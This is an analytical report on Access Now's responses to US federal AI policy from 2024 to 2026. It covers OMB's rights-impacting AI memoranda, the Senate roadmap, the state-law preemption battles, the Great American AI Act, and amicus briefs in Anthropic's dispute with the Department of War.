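An agency first had to decide whether each use of AI was "rights-impacting." The ACLU quoted the definition as AI with a "legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect" on people's civil rights and equal opportunities. The category depends on how the software is used. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its reply to 208 public submissions, gives the example of a program that summarizes text. Testing that program for news articles is very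 different from testing it for veterans' benefit applications.

OMB also listed uses that agencies had to presume were rights-impacting. After public comments, it added biometric identification of suspected criminals and searches in public places that compare one face with many. The Detroit face searches that Access Now had criticized would fit this description if a federal agency carried them out, but the memorandum did not cover the city's police.

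For rights-impacting AI, the minimum practices included:

- assessing the system's impact and testing it in realistic conditions;
- monitoring its performance and periodically having people review its risks;
- consulting the groups it affects and mitigating discrimination;
- notifying people when it contributes to a decision against them, with a human review or appeal;
- letting people opt out in favor of a human where practicable, except in areas such as fraud detection and criminal investigations.

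OMB also told agencies not to use AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. For bias checks, it asked them to use data they could readily access. That eased the conflict between bias checks and data minimization, which Access Now's NTIA filing had not resolved, although an agency with no data on race might struggle to find racial bias.

Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to adopt the practices, stop using the system, get a one-year extension or obtain a waiver, according to ML Strategies. OMB had first proposed August 1 but moved the date after many commenters called it too aggressive. The new deadline was a month past the coalition's one-year target, which the August date would have met, and only seven weeks before President Trump revoked the order.

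Waivers were a serious weakness. An agency's chief AI officer could waive the practices for a particular use, and Young had also given that officer the job of promoting AI within the agency and its benefits to the public. Some commenters wanted to abolish waivers or limit their duration. OMB kept them but required the officer to certify each year that they were still valid and to publish a summary of each one with its justification. Outsiders could use the summaries to criticize a waiver but had no power to overturn it. The ACLU welcomed the transparency but said gaps remained.

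Some exclusions were sensible. The National Law Review noted that an agency did not have to apply the practices when it was only testing a product to decide whether to buy it. The exclusion of national security systems mattered more. Commenters feared that agencies would cite a minor security purpose to exempt law enforcement and immigration systems. OMB replied that federal law limits which systems qualify, and that Biden's order had left it no choice. OMB also excluded federal grants from the memorandum's scope, so the coalition's demand on grantees failed here too.

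OMB refused to ban any use of AI. Commenters had asked it to prohibit emotion recognition, predictive policing and certain risk-scoring systems in law enforcement and immigration. OMB thought its rules addressed their concerns while still allowing beneficial uses of AI. Access Now considered some technologies unacceptable whatever the safeguards, so even full compliance with M-24-10 would not have satisfied it.

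OMB had a better answer to a commenter who wanted explicit protection for everyone in the United States regardless of immigration status. It explained that the memorandum regulated agencies' conduct and deliberately did not limit its scope by who was affected. An asylum seeker's application would therefore get the same safeguards as a citizen's, provided the system was not in an excluded category. This partly fixed what Access Now had disliked in the Blueprint.

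M-24-10 was binding on agencies, but enforcement stayed inside the government. Young wrote that it created no rights or obligations for the public. Commenters suggested tying agencies' budgets to compliance, but OMB declined to commit to that. A person an agency failed to notify would have to rely on another law or hope that OMB intervened.

### The appeal to Congress

Before Biden signed the order, Access Now had been talking to Senate offices about AI legislation and had joined partners in urging more engagement with civil society. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer seemed to agree that an order was not enough, telling The Washington Post days before it came out that "the only real answer is legislative."

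Schumer and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young released a 31-page roadmap on May 15, 2024, according to *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024). It followed nine "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 experts. Morrison Foerster reported that the senators backed federal AI spending of $32 billion a year, a level an earlier national commission had proposed. They left it to Senate committees to consider legislation on many of the risks.

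IBM's chief executive praised the roadmap, but civil society groups were "almost uniformly negative," according to *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024). On May 20, EPIC (2024) and 52 other organizations and advocates released a reply, the "shadow report" *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (Friends of the Earth, 2024). Access Now endorsed it but is not among the thirteen groups that contributed to it.

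The contributors asked Congress for enforceable laws in eleven areas, including racial justice, labor, competition and climate change, and linked to 206 resources as evidence. Two of the areas, privacy and immigration, were longstanding concerns of Access Now. On privacy, the contributors wanted a legal duty of data minimization. On immigration, they went well beyond Access Now's 2022 complaint and called for suspending AI in policing and enforcement until it met essential safeguards. They also objected that the Department of Homeland Security spends millions of dollars on policing technology for local forces, a kind of funding that OMB's memorandum did not cover.

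Access Now criticized the Senate process because 41 percent of forum participants had ties to the tech industry, though that means most did not. Its complaint that the senators held every forum behind closed doors is stronger, since the public could not check whose arguments had prevailed.

Access Now's *U.S. lawmakers should govern AI to help people* pointed out that the word "bias" occurs only three times in the roadmap, two of them in the appendix. The count is some evidence of the senators' priorities, but little evidence of which laws they would support. Escoto called the roadmap "well-intentioned" but said it did nothing about the harms people already faced. The contributors were harsher. They thought it "futile to engage" with the product of such a process and did not analyze it in depth, which makes the shadow report more useful as a collection of evidence than as a legislative proposal.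 Its eleven demands are goals, and Congress would still have had to decide who must do what and who could sue.

A better roadmap probably would not have led to a law that year either. Rumman Chowdhury, a US science envoy who had briefed the senators, thought they were unlikely to advance specific legislation in an election year, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024). She still thought they should have dealt with AI in criminal justice, and with apps that track women's health and access to abortion.

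## How did Access Now respond when the federal policy was reversed?

Access Now responded mainly by signing joint letters defending state AI laws. Demand Progress, a US advocacy group, organized the letters, and more than a hundred organizations signed each one. Access Now was willing to support what the letters said, though it might have written them differently. It does not appear to have published its own statement when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, or at any later step of the reversal.

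### What the administration changed

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, along with a long list of other directives, according to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). Three days later he signed a replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). In it, he credited American leadership in AI to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit, and wrote that keeping it required systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas." The new policy was to sustain and enhance the country's "global artificial intelligence (AI) dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, as quoted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to produce an action plan.

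The revocation did not immediately remove the safeguards on federal agencies. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explained that it did not cancel what agencies had already done under the order. OMB's memorandum M-24-10 therefore stayed in force. Trump told OMB to revise the memorandum, and OMB issued M-25-21 on April 3, 2025, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025).

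M-25-21 kept much of the Biden policy. OMB now applied its minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, which ML Strategies described as AI whose output is the basis for decisions about matters such as civil rights, privacy, health and safety, or access to education, housing, insurance, credit and jobs. Agencies still had to test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor its performance and keep people overseeing it. According to AI for Lawyers' *A New Playbook for Federal AI Risk and Regulation*, they also had to offer a timely remedy or appeal to anyone the system harmed, and suspend any system that did not meet the minimum practices until it did. OMB wrote that rapid innovation must not come "at the expense of the American people."

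Brookings' term "continuity" fairly describes these safeguards, but they survived because OMB chose to keep them. OMB could replace M-24-10 without a vote in Congress, and it did so just over a year after issuing the memo and only four months after the minimum practices were due.

### Who spoke for Access Now

Escoto had been Access Now's main spokesperson on the Blueprint, the Biden order and the Senate roadmap. Access Now has since archived her staff page, where the latest item is from October 2024. De Dora is still its U.S. Policy and Advocacy Manager, and he spoke for it in a court case in March 2026. Access Now may have had less capacity for US AI policy by the time Trump took office, which would help explain why it said so little.

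Access Now's *AI*, a running list of its posts on the subject, has an entry from January 16, 2025, four days before the revocation, and the next is from mid-February. Nothing on the list through October 2026 is about the revocation, M-25-21, the AI Action Plan or Trump's later order against state laws. But the list is incomplete. A press release about that March 2026 court case is listed under Access Now's *Digital Rights* instead. Access Now could therefore have published a statement elsewhere, but a prominent one is unlikely.

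Access Now did criticize the administration on other issues. In October 2025, it published a post saying that the government's reactivated contract with the spyware company Paragon "should alarm everyone."

Access Now came closest to commenting on the change in AI policy on February 14, 2025, after an international AI summit in Paris. In *AI Action Summit*, it complained that "calls for deregulation" dominated AI governance. It criticized Google for revising guidelines that had kept its AI out of weapons and surveillance, but mentioned neither Trump nor the United States. It also said that a new coalition on sustainable AI was weak from the outset because it was non-binding and unfunded.

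Other groups were more direct. Eight days after Trump signed the replacement order, EPIC (2025) called the move irresponsible and said there was no evidence that basic transparency and risk reporting had held AI back.

### The ten-year moratorium

State law became more important after a president showed how easily he could withdraw a federal order. For example, the ACLU's Clearview AI settlement, which Access Now had cited to the FTC in 2022, resolved a lawsuit brought under a state law.

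In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *May 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025). Three days before the vote, in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), Access Now and more than 140 other organizations had asked Congress to reject the moratorium.

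The signatories argued that Congress had failed to pass a comprehensive AI law, so people depended on the states for protection. Two-thirds of states had considered AI laws, including both Republican and Democratic states such as Kentucky, Ohio, North Dakota and New Jersey. The signatories said such laws could address chatbots having sexualized conversations with children, biased decisions about medical care, and fake sexual images of women and girls.

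They also argued that a company would be "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public" even if it deliberately designed an algorithm that caused foreseeable harm. Taken literally, this goes too far. The signatories mentioned state laws "of general applicability," such as those on discrimination and liability for injuries, and did not claim that the moratorium would repeal them. They objected that regulators could not enforce these laws without seeing how an AI system worked.

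This narrower argument is much better. State law may already forbid a landlord from using software that rejects a disproportionate number of disabled applicants, but an applicant who does not know that software made the decision, or what data it used, will struggle to prove anything. A state law requiring disclosure would help, and the moratorium would have suspended that kind of law.

The signatories' evidence about state attorneys general supports their case less well. They wrote that many attorneys general wanted to bring cases that the moratorium would bar. But for California and Massachusetts, they cited official advisories on how existing state law applies to AI, and existing general laws were the most likely to remain usable under the moratorium.

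They also cited M-25-21 against the administration in every letter that year. Trump's own budget office had accepted that high-impact AI needed safeguards, they argued, so it made no sense to invalidate state laws with the same purpose. In May and July they misleadingly described the memorandum as protecting consumers from AI harms in employment, lending and education. M-25-21 covers only federal agencies and places no duty on a private lender. By November they had corrected this to refer to agencies' use of AI. An administration can consistently hold itself to stricter rules than it wants for companies, but if an automated decision about a federal benefit is risky enough to need testing and an appeal, it is hard to see why a similar decision by an insurer would not be.

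Under the Senate's version, states in effect had to accept the moratorium to receive federal broadband money. Access Now signed another letter, which Demand Progress sent to senators on June 25 under the same title. The signatories called the condition "budgetary blackmail" and said it made the proposal worse.

On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, and Trump signed the budget bill without it on July 4. The coalition later cited the vote as proof that Americans had rejected preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, "as a concept." The vote is weaker evidence than the coalition claimed, because senators were rejecting one ten-year ban that came with a threat to broadband money, and someone could oppose that combination but still favor a national standard.

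### The case for one national rule

Trump kept pressing for preemption. In November 2025 he wrote that "overregulation by the States" threatened an engine of growth and called for "one Federal Standard," as JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reported.

There is a serious case for this. Developers usually release a large AI model as one product for the whole country, and cannot easily train a separate version for each state. If state rules conflict, a developer may have to follow the strictest everywhere, so legislators in California or New York would in effect make policy for people who never voted for them. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce partly to deal with problems like this. Complying with many different laws also costs startups proportionally more than large companies. If those costs slow American developers but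 not their foreign competitors, the country could lose its lead in AI without anyone becoming safer.

The 2025 letters contain only a partial reply. The signatories argued that people adopt a technology sooner when they trust it, and that holding companies accountable builds trust, as it did during the industrial revolution and after the arrival of the car. This is plausible, but it supports regulation in general and doesn't explain why fifty states should do the regulating. Cars are an awkward example, since federal safety standards for building them generally override differing state standards. But Congress did create federal standards for cars when it limited the states, while the moratorium would have put nothing in place of the state laws. That is a good reason to oppose the moratorium, even for someone who wants uniform rules.

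None of the letters directly addressed competition with other countries, the reason Trump stressed most.

### From the Action Plan to the December order

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. Access Now and its partners wrote to Trump the same day because they had heard that the plan would preempt state laws. They told him there was "no acceptable version of an AI moratorium." Demand Progress again organized the letter.

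The plan took a milder approach to state AI laws. The White House wrote that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage," but also that the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass prudent laws. According to EPIC's *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), the plan told OMB to work with agencies that fund AI-related programs so that they would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where the state's rules might make it less effective. The plan also directed OSTP, which had written the Blueprint, to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

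In November, the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill, according to MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. Congress passes that bill every year, so an unpopular measure has a better chance of passing if it is attached. Access Now signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), dated November 19, which repeated most of the earlier arguments. The coalition had grown to more than 250 organizations, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). State lawmakers and attorneys general from both parties also objected, and the text of the defense bill released on December 7 did not include preemption.

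Four days later Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He proposed to challenge laws he called "cumbersome" and replace them with a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI," as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Trump Administration Takes Aim at AI Accountability Laws* (2025). A draft circulated in November would have set up a task force to sue states. It would also have withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Matsui (2025), a letter from opponents in Congress. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so Trump still had to rely on the courts, financial pressure or Congress.

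### The Great American AI Act

Congress took up preemption again on June 4, 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. They argued for greater uniformity and said that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Their draft would preempt certain state AI laws for three years but, unlike the moratorium, would also set federal rules, including transparency duties for the largest developers.

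Access Now did not sign the May letter, published by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), in which advocacy groups asked Trahan to leave the negotiations. On June 18, it joined more than 130 other groups in signing Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). The June letter is the best argued of the five and the only one that addresses conflicting state rules. The signatories argued that there was no "patchwork" because few regulatory bills had passed and states had deliberately harmonized them.

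If that is right, it weakens the main case for preemption, and the draft would have erased fewer existing protections than the coalition's language suggested. The larger loss would then be the laws states could not pass during the three years. The signatories did name some existing laws they thought were at risk, such as rules in Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas and Kentucky requiring self-driving cars to be able to stop safely if their systems fail. They also wrote that the sponsors had admitted the draft would override California's laws on AI transparency and on tracing AI-generated content.

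Supporters said the preemption was narrow because states would lose only the power to regulate how companies develop AI, and could still regulate how they deploy it. The coalition answered that this distinction would fail in practice. If a state bans chatbots that explain how to build a bioweapon, for example, a developer has to train its model to refuse, and can then argue that the state is regulating development.

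That argument is persuasive for general-purpose chatbots, where one company often builds the model and runs the service. It is weaker for the coalition's other example, an algorithm that denies loans by race, because a state could order the bank to stop using the algorithm without taking action against its developer. In both cases, though, the coalition is right that an attorney general with a small budget may drop a case against a rich company that can spend years disputing which side of the line a law is on.

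The signatories said they did not oppose a national approach. They wanted "a strong federal floor" on which states could build, and said Congress should not preempt state laws until it offered far stronger protections in each area. Congress was nowhere near offering such protections.

Industry and labor groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Meanwhile, Illinois enacted a law on large AI developers in July 2026, and by November New York had opened registration for its RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The draft's supporters had wanted to bring both laws under a federal standard.

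### The Pentagon case

Access Now also took a position on the US military's use of AI when it joined three other groups in a brief to a federal court in California on March 13, 2026. The case was between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the court had to decide whether the department could punish it for refusing.

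The groups supported neither side. In Tech Justice Law's *Statement* (2026), they argued that AI is already dangerous even when a person makes the final decision to strike, because software recommends targets so quickly that human approval becomes a "rubber stamp." They wrote that the US military was using Claude this way in Iran and risked breaking the rules of war that protect civilians. Maddy Batt of Tech Justice Law added that Anthropic's limits would still permit mass surveillance of non-citizens in the United States, the people Access Now had wanted the Blueprint to protect.

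De Dora, speaking for Access Now in Tech Justice Law's release, said that neither a company nor the department gets to define lawful use for itself, and that the ban on war crimes applies to both. Access Now had made a similar argument to NTIA about industry codes of conduct. Here it applied that argument to a company that many people were praising for its restraint.

Access Now joined a second brief on June 24, according to Tech Justice Law's *Tech and Human Rights Groups File Amicus Brief* (2026). In August a federal court in California found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel measure that labels the company a supply-chain risk under a different law, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).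 The reported grounds, free speech in the California court and national security in the appeals court, differ from the groups' argument about civilians.
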